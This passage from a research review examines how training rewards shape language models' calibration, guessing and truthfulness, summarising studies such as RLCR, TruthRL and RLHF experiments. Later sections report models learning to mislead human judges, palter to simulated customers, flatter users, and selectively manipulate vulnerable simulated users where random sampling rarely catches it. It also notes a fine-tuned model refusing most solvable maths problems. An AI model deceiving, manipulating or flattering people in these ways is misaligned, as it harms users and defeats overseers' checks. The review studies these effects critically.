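RLVR lowered ECE on HotpotQA, but the other scores suggest that it didn't improve calibration. If a model states 100% confidence every time, its ECE and Brier score both equal its error rate. The RLVR model got 37.0% of the HotpotQA questions wrong, and both scores were 0.37. On the other six datasets it got 46.1% wrong, and both were 0.46. It must have been stating close to 100% nearly every time. The untrained model's figures imply an average confidence of about 93%, so training raised confidence. ECE fell on HotpotQA only because accuracy rose by 23 points. On the other six datasets, accuracy hardly changed, and the extra confidence made ECE worse.

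RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 0.9 points and reduced the ECE there to 0.03. That low ECE somewhat overstates how informative RLCR's confidence is. A model that was right 62% of the time and always stated 62% confidence would have a Brier score of about 0.24, slightly worse than RLCR's 0.21. AUROC measures the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, with 0.5 equivalent to a coin flip. On HotpotQA, RLCR scored 0.69 and RLVR 0.50, so RLCR's confidence gives a modest amount of information about which answers to check, and RLVR's gives none.

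Outside HotpotQA, RLCR halved the calibration error to 0.21, which is still high. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. Since only one answer can be right, the total shouldn't exceed 1. It stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but went above 1 on unfamiliar datasets, which means the model gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

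The mathematics results follow the same pattern. After training on 15,000 problems, RLVR and RLCR reached nearly the same accuracy on three mathematics test sets (72.9% and 72.7%, up from 56.1%), but RLVR's ECE was 0.26 and RLCR's was 0.10. On other subjects, RLVR raised the ECE from 0.45 to 0.49 and RLCR lowered it to 0.25, though RLCR was 1.6 points less accurate than RLVR. A third version began with supervised training on 500 solutions to which a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had added an analysis of what might be wrong. It had the lowest ECE, 0.08 on mathematics and 0.18 elsewhere, but also the lowest accuracy on other subjects, 43.8%, which was four points lower than before any training. Damani and colleagues suspect that the supervised stage caused forgetting.

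Apart from the reward, the two arms differ only in that RLCR's prompt includes an instruction to analyze uncertainty before stating a confidence. To separate the effects, Damani and colleagues had the RLVR model write the same analysis, which lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09. The reward therefore explains most of the gain.

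The classifier in the table is a second network of the same size, trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. It did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, and on mathematics it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67). So training can apply the penalty for misplaced confidence to a separate network instead of the language model, but that network still has to learn from the checker's results.

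Tan and colleagues avoided the difference in prompts by having their models state a confidence under every reward, including the one that didn't depend on it. They used small Qwen and Gemma models. Models scored only on whether they were right were the most overconfident, and overconfidence generally shrank as the penalty for it grew. The exception was one Qwen model on hard mathematics, where it often broke the required answer format. When the reward covered calibration but not correctness, accuracy collapsed, as the calculations predict, to 0.04% or less on all four datasets.

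### Supervised training from the same answer key

An answer key can also be used for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to give the right option a high probability. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) compared this with RLVR in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, using three Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models trained on 500 examples from each of two tasks, answering multiple-choice commonsense questions and classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. Confidence here is the probability the model gives to its answer token, not a number it writes out.

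The models were extremely overconfident before training, so the abstract's statement that RLVR "produces extremely overconfident models" is true but easy to misread. Across three model sizes and four test sets, RLVR's ECE was lower than the untrained model's and higher than the supervised model's in all twelve comparisons. These are the figures for the smallest model on CommonsenseQA.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
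|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 0.30 |
| Supervised | 68.6% | 0.07 |
| RLVR | 73.7% | 0.24 |

Accuracy and ECE add up to about 98% for RLVR and 97% for the untrained model, so average confidence was close to the maximum in both. As on HotpotQA, the error shrank because accuracy grew, and Yaldiz and colleagues interpret it the same way. The error also shrank on the two test sets they count as out-of-domain, another set of commonsense questions and another safe-or-unsafe task, where RLVR still improved accuracy. This doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues, whose other test sets covered quite different subjects.

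They then looked into why confidence hardly moved. They sampled 64 responses per training question from the untrained models, and in 95% to nearly 100% of them the answer token had a probability above 99%. Reinforcement learning therefore had almost no less confident responses to strengthen.

In a further test, they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another case that led to the opposite answer. The model changed its answer in 92 to 100% of cases, and still gave the new answer a probability close to 1. By the time it reaches the answer token, the model is mostly restating the conclusion of the preceding text. The token's probability therefore measures how clearly that text points to an answer, not how likely the answer is to be true. Damani and colleagues had the same problem when they used token probability as the RLVR model's confidence, and its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.36.

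This complicates the comparison with supervised training, because the supervised models answered without reasoning first. The two arms therefore differ in what the token probability means as well as in the penalty. I would expect supervised training to do well on this measure anyway, because its penalty is log loss, a proper scoring rule, applied to the same probability that serves as the confidence. The experiment does show that right-or-wrong rewards leave existing overconfidence in place.

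Yaldiz and colleagues partly fixed the miscalibration by treating the answer token separately. When the answer is wrong, their method trains that token toward equal probabilities for all the options. On CommonsenseQA, this lowered the smallest model's ECE from 0.24 to 0.16 without changing its accuracy. For the 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 2.7 points. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares more training methods, including direct preference optimization and a second reinforcement learning algorithm. It traces the miscalibration to updates whose size depends on how much better an attempt scored than expected.

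### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Reasoning models reason at length before they answer, and developers produce them largely through RLVR. In 2025 several groups asked whether this training had made them less reliable about facts. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu et al., 2025) compared twelve released reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, and grouped the reasoning models by how they were trained.

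- **Supervised training on reasoning, then reinforcement learning.** All four models improved on both sets. DeepSeek-R1 answered 28.5% of SimpleQA correctly, against 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3.
- **Reinforcement learning only.** All three models lost accuracy on TriviaQA. One fell from 45.4% to 15.5%.
- **Supervised training only, usually on a stronger model's reasoning.** Average accuracy fell for all five, by between 0.4 and 9.6 points.

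Calibration followed the same pattern in the models that Yao and colleagues checked. They measured confidence by the agreement among ten sampled answers. The expected calibration error fell from 0.146 to 0.12 in a model trained with both stages and rose by 0.042 in one trained with reinforcement learning only.

These results are weaker evidence about false beliefs than the title suggests. The study counts any loss of accuracy as hallucination, so a model that never finishes its answer is scored the same as one that asserts a falsehood. This matters for the models trained by reinforcement learning alone. In about 18% of one such model's failures on SimpleQA, it repeated the same flawed thought, sometimes until it ran out of space without answering. The study also reports that a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state, could no longer predict which answers would be right.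 I would put no weight on this result, because nine of the ten probe accuracies in the table are identical to the models' own scores on TriviaQA, and one of those nine is 15.5%, far worse than a coin flip for a yes-or-no prediction.

The larger problem is that the developers of these models chose different data, rewards and amounts of training, so nobody can tell which of these made the difference. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and call for controlled runs. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* treats the comparison as a source of hypotheses for the same reason. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found sharply higher hallucination rates on three other benchmarks after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long reasoning. It attributes the increase to a reward based only on the final answer. That fits the argument about unpenalized intermediate steps, but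 its comparison has the same weakness.

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about models with both stages. It finds more consistent evidence that reinforcement learning makes models answer rather than abstain, even when a question has no answer. Researchers can test this directly by changing the reward for "I don't know".

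### Making a mistake cost more than "I don't know"

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, did that with two open models, Llama 3.1 (8B) and Qwen2.5 (7B). Their three-level reward gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the one-point error penalty from the calculations, so a model should answer when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. For comparison, they also trained versions with a two-level reward, which gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, including "I don't know". They trained both versions on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives Llama's averages over all four.

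| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From memory* | | | |
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Two-level reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| *With retrieved documents in the prompt* | | | |
| Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Two-level reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-level reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

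The rows for answers from memory illustrate the guessing argument. With the two-level reward, the model stopped saying "I don't know" altogether. Of the 14.8 points of abstentions, 4.6 became right answers and 10.2 became false ones, so accuracy and the rate of false answers both rose.

With documents, training with the three-level reward led to 7.8 points fewer right answers and 28.9 points fewer wrong answers than training with the two-level reward. In net terms, about one in five of the guesses the model withheld would have been right. That is well below the 50% above which guessing earns more reward on average than abstaining, so abstaining was the better choice under this reward. The loss of right answers was larger for Qwen without documents. After three-level training, it got 18.6% of the questions right and abstained on more than two thirds of them, whereas it got 28.6% right after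 two-level training and 22.7% before any training.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, using CRAG with documents. By the same arithmetic, a reward of −0.5 should make the model answer when its chance of being right is above 25%, and a reward of 0.5 only when that chance is above 75%.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
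| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model moved in the predicted direction each time. Wei and colleagues conclude that the neutral reward works best, but they measure truthfulness as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the same as the neutral reward. If "I don't know" were worth half a point to the user, the model trained with that reward would score higher, by about 52 to 49. The experiment shows that a developer can choose how often a model guesses, but it doesn't establish how often the model should guess.

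The three-level model also abstained largely when it should have. On a subset of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, it abstained on 84.5% and got the rest wrong, while the two-level model got nearly all of them wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unlike its training data, the three-level model abstained on only 2.7% and answered 84.6% correctly, slightly more than before training.

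A supervised alternative did much worse there. For its training data, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each question and, if none was right, replaced the stored answer with "I don't know". The model fine-tuned on those labels refused 91.3% of the GSM8K problems, although it could solve 83% of them before fine-tuning. It had apparently learned to say "I don't know" but not when to say it. With reinforcement learning, abstaining earns less reward than answering whenever the model's other attempts at the question tend to succeed, and this comparison is updated as the model improves.

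Plain supervised training on the right answers was worse still for truthfulness. It raised the share of false answers Llama gave from memory to 75.2%, from 53.1%, and lowered its accuracy. But Yaldiz and colleagues got their best calibration from supervised training. I think the results differ because the two groups measured different things. Supervised training can give an option a sensible probability of 40% while teaching the model to always assert something, and a user who sees only the assertion doesn't benefit from the 40%.

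### From mathematics to factual questions

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a model that learns to judge its own answers in one subject can also do so in another. They trained a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters only on mathematics.

Wu and colleagues first tried stating the penalty in the question, as Kalai and colleagues had proposed for evaluations. Each training prompt included a randomly chosen confidence threshold, which determined the penalty for a wrong answer. But the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and it abstained too much even when there was no penalty for a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues attribute this to noise in the training signal. The penalties did vary widely, from one point at a threshold of 50% to 99 points at 99%.

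Their next version had the model state a confidence and averaged the reward over all thresholds, like the many quizzes in the theory. They also rescaled the reward so that no single penalty could become huge. When every threshold is equally likely, this gives exactly the RLCR reward. This time the training worked. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard math problems, the model answered 39.5% correctly, compared with 36.1% after ordinary right-or-wrong training. Its calibration error, measured with a smoothed version of ECE, was 0.18, compared with 0.56 after ordinary training.

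Wu and colleagues then gave the model SimpleQA, whose obscure factual questions have nothing to do with its training.

| SimpleQA | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.2% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| After calibration training on mathematics | 5.8% | 0.46 | 0.70 |

The model was no more accurate than before but stated much lower confidence, which is good evidence that some of the skill transfers. Wu and colleagues also say the result makes the model comparable to Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two frontier models of 2025, but the comparison is weak. Grok-4's error was clearly lower, at 0.31. Gemini's was 0.45, the same as the small model's, but Gemini was right on 54.5% of the questions, so it could get that error by stating 100% confidence every time. The small model stated about 50% confidence on average and was right 6% of the time.

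One can calculate from the published figures that if a user had hidden every answer with a stated confidence below 50%, the user would still have seen false answers to between 40 and 46% of the questions, down from between 80 and 86% before training. Training on mathematics therefore removed about half of the confident false answers about subjects it never covered.

One baseline in this study uses the critic, a second network that the reinforcement learning algorithm trains to predict how much reward a response will earn. Under right-or-wrong scoring, this amounts to predicting whether the answer is right, and training penalizes every bad prediction. On BeyondAIME the critic's calibration error was 0.06, the lowest of any method, while the same kind of run left the language model's own stated confidence badly calibrated. Ordinary RLVR of this type therefore already produces a calibrated predictor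 of correctness, but in a separate network from the one that answers the user. The critic carried over poorly to SimpleQA, however, with an error of 0.67.

Wu and colleagues also tried to catch false steps inside a solution, which a reward for the final answer tends to miss. The model gave its confidence in each step, and the reward compared the lowest confidence with whether the final answer was correct. Training on this signal alone made the model better at distinguishing the steps GPT-5 judged sound from those it judged faulty, raising the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.79. Using the product of the confidences instead of the lowest one worked less well. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to about 11%, a reasonable confidence for a solution that fails, so the model could score well while staying overconfident about every step.

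### What a model learns about its own errors

A model could become better calibrated by learning how often it is right about particular subjects or by learning to notice when it is unsure. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, separated the two. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics never appeared in training. The correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 afterwards.

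Yax and colleagues then asked whether the new confidence tracked accuracy, which the models had trained to predict, or consistency. Consistency is how far a model concentrates its probability on one option, right or wrong. It is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability.

For example, a question about the capital of Australia might have four options. A model that puts 97% on Canberra and 1% on each of the others has an accuracy of 0.97 and a consistency of about 0.88. A model that puts 97% on Sydney and 1% on each of the others has the same consistency but an accuracy of 0.01. A model that puts 25% on each option has an accuracy of 0.25 and a consistency of 0. If confidence follows consistency, low confidence will identify the model that is guessing but miss the one that is wrong about Sydney.

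On questions close to the training data, confidence tracked accuracy more closely than it tracked consistency. One model's confidence on arithmetic had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On questions further from the training data, confidence tracked consistency more closely. When the same model was trained and tested on different branches of medicine, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. It tended to state high confidence when it reliably chose a wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of blind guessing, although it did worse than that on many questions. Confidence began to track consistency early in training and did so on every dataset, while its tracking of accuracy developed later and did not extend far beyond questions like those in training.

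This makes sense because a model can recognize that it is wrong about Sydney only if a checker has taught it that it gets this question, or very similar ones, wrong. Consistency is available for any question, because it is a property of the model's own state. But a model can learn a false belief from its training text as firmly as a true one, and consistency doesn't distinguish the two. A penalty for confident error therefore teaches the model to lower its confidence where its answers are inconsistent, but it can't teach the model to doubt a firm mistake on a subject where nothing has ever contradicted it.

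Such mistakes are not rare. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 TriviaQA questions and sampled three more answers to each. All three extra answers agreed with the original for four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. The numbers are tiny, but asking again would have exposed only some of these errors.

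I think this fits fairly well with the successful transfer from mathematics to SimpleQA. Before calibration training, the models in these studies stated very high confidence nearly all the time, whether or not they were guessing. Learning to report when their answers waver would be a big improvement, and according to Yax and colleagues, this is the kind of learning that transfers. It would catch many of a small model's guesses about obscure facts but miss its firm errors, which roughly matches the AUROC of 0.70 and the halving of confident falsehoods.

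But this is a conjecture, because nobody has run the same analysis on the models trained with RLCR. Yax and colleagues used supervised training and multiple-choice questions, and read the confidence from a small added layer. Their models also answered without reasoning, which might reveal a conflict between two of a model's beliefs. On the other hand, the RLCR model reported high confidence in contradictory answers on unfamiliar subjects. A model that reported its own consistency accurately wouldn't do that, so RLCR may not yet fully use even the easier signal on those subjects.

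### How far small models can stand in for large ones

Almost all of these experiments used open models with between 2 and 9 billion weights, most of them from the Qwen family. The design requires training the same model several times, and few groups outside the large companies can afford to do that with a big model. I don't think size matters much for the direction of an effect. Simple arithmetic shows that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing, and the experiments confirm that real training runs respond to that reward.

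The sizes of the effects may differ in larger models. A larger model has learned more facts, so training has fewer guesses to suppress, and a larger share of the remaining errors may be firm false beliefs. It may also start out better calibrated. Yaldiz and colleagues saw no consistent trend in calibration between 1.7 and 8 billion weights, which gives little basis for extrapolating to models many times larger. The loss of accuracy could also shrink with size, if it comes from a small network having to learn two things at once.

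Frontier developers also mix many rewards in one training process, and outsiders rarely know which. In Wu and colleagues' tests on SimpleQA, calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.10 for GPT-5 and 0.45 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Gemini answered more questions correctly. Something in how the two companies built their models caused this large difference. A reward for calibration is an obvious candidate, but that is a guess without the training details or a controlled run at that scale.

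## Experiments in which people, or models of people, are the judges

When a judge's approval determines a model's reward, a false belief lowers that reward only if the judge notices it. Experiments can test whether judges reward models for being right or for seeming right. Training needs far more verdicts than most researchers can afford, so nearly all of these experiments train against a model of a judge and use people, if at all, to assess the result. They are therefore weaker evidence about people than their titles suggest.

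### What people's choices reward

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. An early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), analyzed part of hh-rlhf, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people had marked the response they preferred in each pair. The researchers labeled each response with features, such as whether it was truthful and whether it matched the user's beliefs, and used a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature raised the chance that people would prefer a response. The regression correctly predicted the preferred response in 71.3% of pairs not used to fit it, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion weights.

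All else equal, a response was more likely to win if it matched the user's beliefs, and this was consistently one of the most predictive features. Truthful responses were also more likely to win.

Agreeing with a user is correct when the user is right, for example about Canberra being the capital of Australia. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) therefore took into account whether the user's claim was valid, in hh-rlhf and two other datasets. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The pressure to agree seems to vary with the subject, the user's openness and how the raters worked. This is a much weaker claim than the older one that training on human preferences generally makes models flatter users.

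Neither analysis involved training a model. Training pushes a model toward whatever raises the score, so a small bias in the data might become a large one in the model, or hardly matter if truthful responses raise the score more.

### Paid judges before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on two tasks, using rewards that imitate human approval, then paid people to judge outputs from before and after the training.

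QuALITY is a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues kept two answer options per question, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. A version of Llama 2 with seven billion weights had to choose one and argue for it. One reward model was trained on people's verdicts on such arguments, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses to their own prompts. The 35 judges were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide.

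APPS is a set of programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. It had no large collection of human verdicts, so Wen and colleagues based a substitute on a pilot study. In that study, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged programs. They had ten minutes and could run the code, and they checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. Wen and colleagues therefore set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem. This reward agreed with the judges' verdicts almost as well as the judges agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

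Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs, but approval rose.

| Run | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs that judges approved | Judges' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward from verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| QuALITY, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| APPS, reward from two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

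The abstract gives the increases in wrongly approved outputs as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points, and the relative increases are about 60%. In the toy model of approval, the judge's chance of catching an error fell from 0.59 to 0.35 in the first run. The judges had only two options, so their error rate of 58.5% was worse than chance.

Careless judging doesn't explain the increase in errors. On QuALITY, the judges used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. On APPS, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the run, made more errors after the model was trained.

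The judges' comments suggest how the outputs misled them. Before training, the QuALITY model sometimes started by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One judge cited its made-up statistics as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read, so judges relied on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

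Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, using the answer key for QuALITY and all the unit tests for APPS. The rest of the procedure stayed the same, so the results can be compared fairly directly with those from training on imitated approval. The models trained on correctness did better on both measures. Their correctness went up, and the share of their wrong outputs that judges approved rose far less. On QuALITY, their explanations were generally unconvincing, and judges often chose "unsure".

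### The missing story

Three other researchers later examined the code and found that the training program had seldom given the QuALITY models enough of the passage to answer the question. It cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o rated the remaining text insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. When the researchers reran the original setup, the trained models gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

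The reward models scored each argument from the question, the two options and the argument, without the passage. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but had almost no way to check whether it was. An appendix table by Wen and colleagues omits the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the language model's inputs, so a reader could easily take the omission as shorthand.

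The three researchers then repeated the run with the Chatbot Arena reward, this time giving the full passage to both the language model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original run.

They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, because Llama 2 can't take in the longest passages, had the model reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. To separate the effect of these changes from that of the passages, they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the passages again. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so access to the passage explains most of the improvement. In the original run, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. This no longer happened, even without the passages, so the fall must have depended on the older model or the prompts.

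The repair covers one run out of three, and the researchers did not repeat the human study, so it is not known whether people find the repaired model's remaining errors more convincing than its earlier ones. Suppose training raised the share of wrong answers that judges approve from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original run. With 28% of the repaired model's answers wrong, about 20% of all its answers would be false and approved, compared with about 24% before training. In the original run, with half the answers wrong, the same figure would have risen from about 23% to 35%. By these rough estimates, a model can become more persuasive when wrong and still leave people with fewer false beliefs, if it is wrong less often.

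The APPS result holds up better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favored dense, unreadable code, but the three researchers would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the reward in that run came from two easy tests, not from a person or a model of a person, so the run is evidence about a weak answer checker that happens to resemble a hurried programmer.

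The original authors replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They wanted to study what models learn from limited supervision, and people with little time can't check a long article against every argument. They added that many developers with less computing power than the largest companies also shorten their training texts.

The first part of this reply is somewhat convincing, since reading 5,000 tokens takes about a quarter of an hour and the judges had three minutes. But a judge with three minutes and the passage can at least look up a quotation, which a reward model without the passage can't do. In the earlier debate experiments that inspired this design, the judges also lacked the passage, but they could use a tool to see which quotations were genuine. Cutting the passage for the language model removes most of its opportunity to be right, so persuasion is nearly the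 only way left to earn more reward. That change doesn't imitate the conditions of any judge.

The two sides' results suggest that a judge's approval tracks truth to the extent that the judge can check it. When the reward model had no access to the passage, training improved the arguments but not the answers. Similarly, training with two easy tests produced programs that pass easy tests. When the reward model had access to the passage, accuracy rose by 23 points under the same kind of preference reward.

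### When claims part from beliefs

A model that misleads its judges may have come to believe the falsehood, or it may assert the claim while still treating it as false. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these cases in *Machine Bullshit*. The title follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced with indifference to whether it is true.

Their Bullshit Index compares the probability that a model gives a statement, when asked a separate multiple-choice question, with whether it asserts the statement (1) or not (0). With r for the correlation between the two,

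index = 1 − |r|.

Suppose a model gives five statements a probability of 90% and five others 10%. If it asserts only the first five, the index is 0. If it also asserts two of the five it disbelieves, the index is about 0.35, and if it asserts four of them, about 0.67. If it asserts only the five it disbelieves, the index is again 0, because its claims still depend on its beliefs.

The main experiment takes place in a simulated shop. A customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can see only the prices of three products. The assistant has a table of the products' features. Liang and colleagues took 1,200 such scenarios and made three versions of each, in which the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it, or had no entry for it in the table. They then compared Llama 3 (8B) before and after RLHF that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction.

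| Information in the assistant's table | Claims the feature is there | Says it is unknown | Claims it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| No entry | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

The assistant's claims matched its table 71% of the time before training and 44% after, averaged over the three versions. The middle row matters most for truthfulness because admitting ignorance was the only accurate response there, and training nearly eliminated it.

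The model's beliefs changed much less than its claims, and the index rose from 0.38 to 0.67. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth rather than confused about it. If so, approval removed most of the connection between the model's beliefs and its claims instead of rewarding false beliefs. The model's true beliefs therefore no longer helped the customer much.

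The training also increased paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, by 57.8 percentage points. An assistant palters if it praises a fund's past returns and leaves out the risk. An answer checker that compared each sentence with the facts would not detect this. A regression on the customers' decisions linked each instance of paltering to a loss of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after, on a scale from −1 for the worst purchase to 1 for the best.

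The design limits these results in two ways. The customer was another language model, Llama 3.1 (70B), and it couldn't see the features when it gave its rating, so it had almost no ability to check such claims. The assistant's prompt also contained the truth, so the experiment provides little evidence about facts a model has to recall from its weights. The habit spread weakly to other settings. In tests with 100 other assistant roles, from car sales to dating advice, the trained model's use of paltering and three other misleading techniques rose by 7 to 10 points, compared with 27 to 58 points in the shop.

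### Rating the advice after the purchase

The shop and the trained models came from an earlier experiment in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which tested a remedy. A customer who rates advice on the spot has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues therefore let the customer decide what to buy, simulated the result, and only then asked for the rating. They call this method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

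Two hundred people recruited online tested the trained models. Half used a model trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on hindsight ratings. Each person had a requirement to meet, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy a product, and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product.

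| Outcome with real people | Model trained on immediate ratings | Model trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the result, people rated the two models almost identically. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. Customers of the first model would have done better, on average, by buying nothing, which counts as 0. The ratings correlated significantly with the value of people's decisions for the hindsight model but not for the first.

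This experiment is better evidence about people than most of the others here, because the raters were real people and the outcome was objective. But it covered only ten scenarios, the researchers had generated the answers in advance, and a language model supplied all the ratings used in training.

Feedback from simulated hindsight is also limited by the simulator's knowledge. If the simulator and the assistant share a false belief, such as that two drugs interact when they don't, the simulated outcome will confirm the belief and the assistant won't be penalized. Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even if the simulator makes mistakes, because the assistant can't influence those mistakes and so gains nothing by being overly optimistic. That argument holds for persuasion but not for shared false beliefs. This problem hardly arises in the shop, because the true features are on record.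 For medical or financial advice, somebody would have to supply the real outcome.

The hindsight model also did somewhat better outside the shop, averaging 0.50 on a hallucination benchmark, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the model trained on immediate ratings. The last two scores suggest that learning to mislead customers had hardly changed how the model answered unrelated factual questions.

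### Annotators and users

The people who give feedback in RLHF do so under very different conditions. Annotators are paid to compare responses under written instructions, usually about somebody else's problem. The developer can give them more time, sources to consult, or a bonus for accuracy. Users who click a thumbs-up button are rating a conversation about their own question. They have no instructions, and they often already hold a view that the response has confirmed or challenged.

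This gives a model more to gain from pleasing users than from pleasing annotators. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

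This behavior is hard to catch by sampling. A developer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would expect to find two with vulnerable users and have a 13% chance of finding none. Average ratings wouldn't reveal it either, because manipulated users give high ratings.

The users in that experiment were simulated, and the researchers deliberately made some of them vulnerable, so it shows what a model can learn from such users but not how many real users are like them. The researchers who repaired the QuALITY experiment also doubt that its results reveal much about ordinary training on annotators' verdicts. They accept, however, that training on user feedback has misled people in real products. The best-known case is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which flattered users after an update in 2025.

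Users have one advantage over annotators because they sometimes learn whether the advice was good, for example after installing the software or buying the television. The hindsight experiment suggests that asking the same people later can matter more than choosing different people, although most users never come back to correct a rating.

### Paying for a confident tone

A reward model can have biases that nobody intended. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favor high stated confidence. They took pairs of responses, one known to be better than the other, from a benchmark for reward models and added a random confidence score to each response. When they compared two copies of the same response, one with a confidence score between 7 and 10 and the other between 0 and 3, the reward models consistently rated the more confident copy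 higher, whether the response was the better or the worse of its pair.

This bias works against calibration because it rewards a confident error more than a hesitant one. It isn't direct evidence about people, though, because the data used to train reward models rarely include confidence scores. The models must have generalized from something else, perhaps from people's liking for an assured tone or just from high numbers.

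Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 (8B) and another open model with several versions of the reward to see what the bias does in training. These are the results for Llama 3 on CommonsenseQA when it answered without reasoning first.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 71.8% | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary reward model | 76.4% | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary reward model, with some prompts that ask for confidence | 77.5% | 0.22 | 0.51 |
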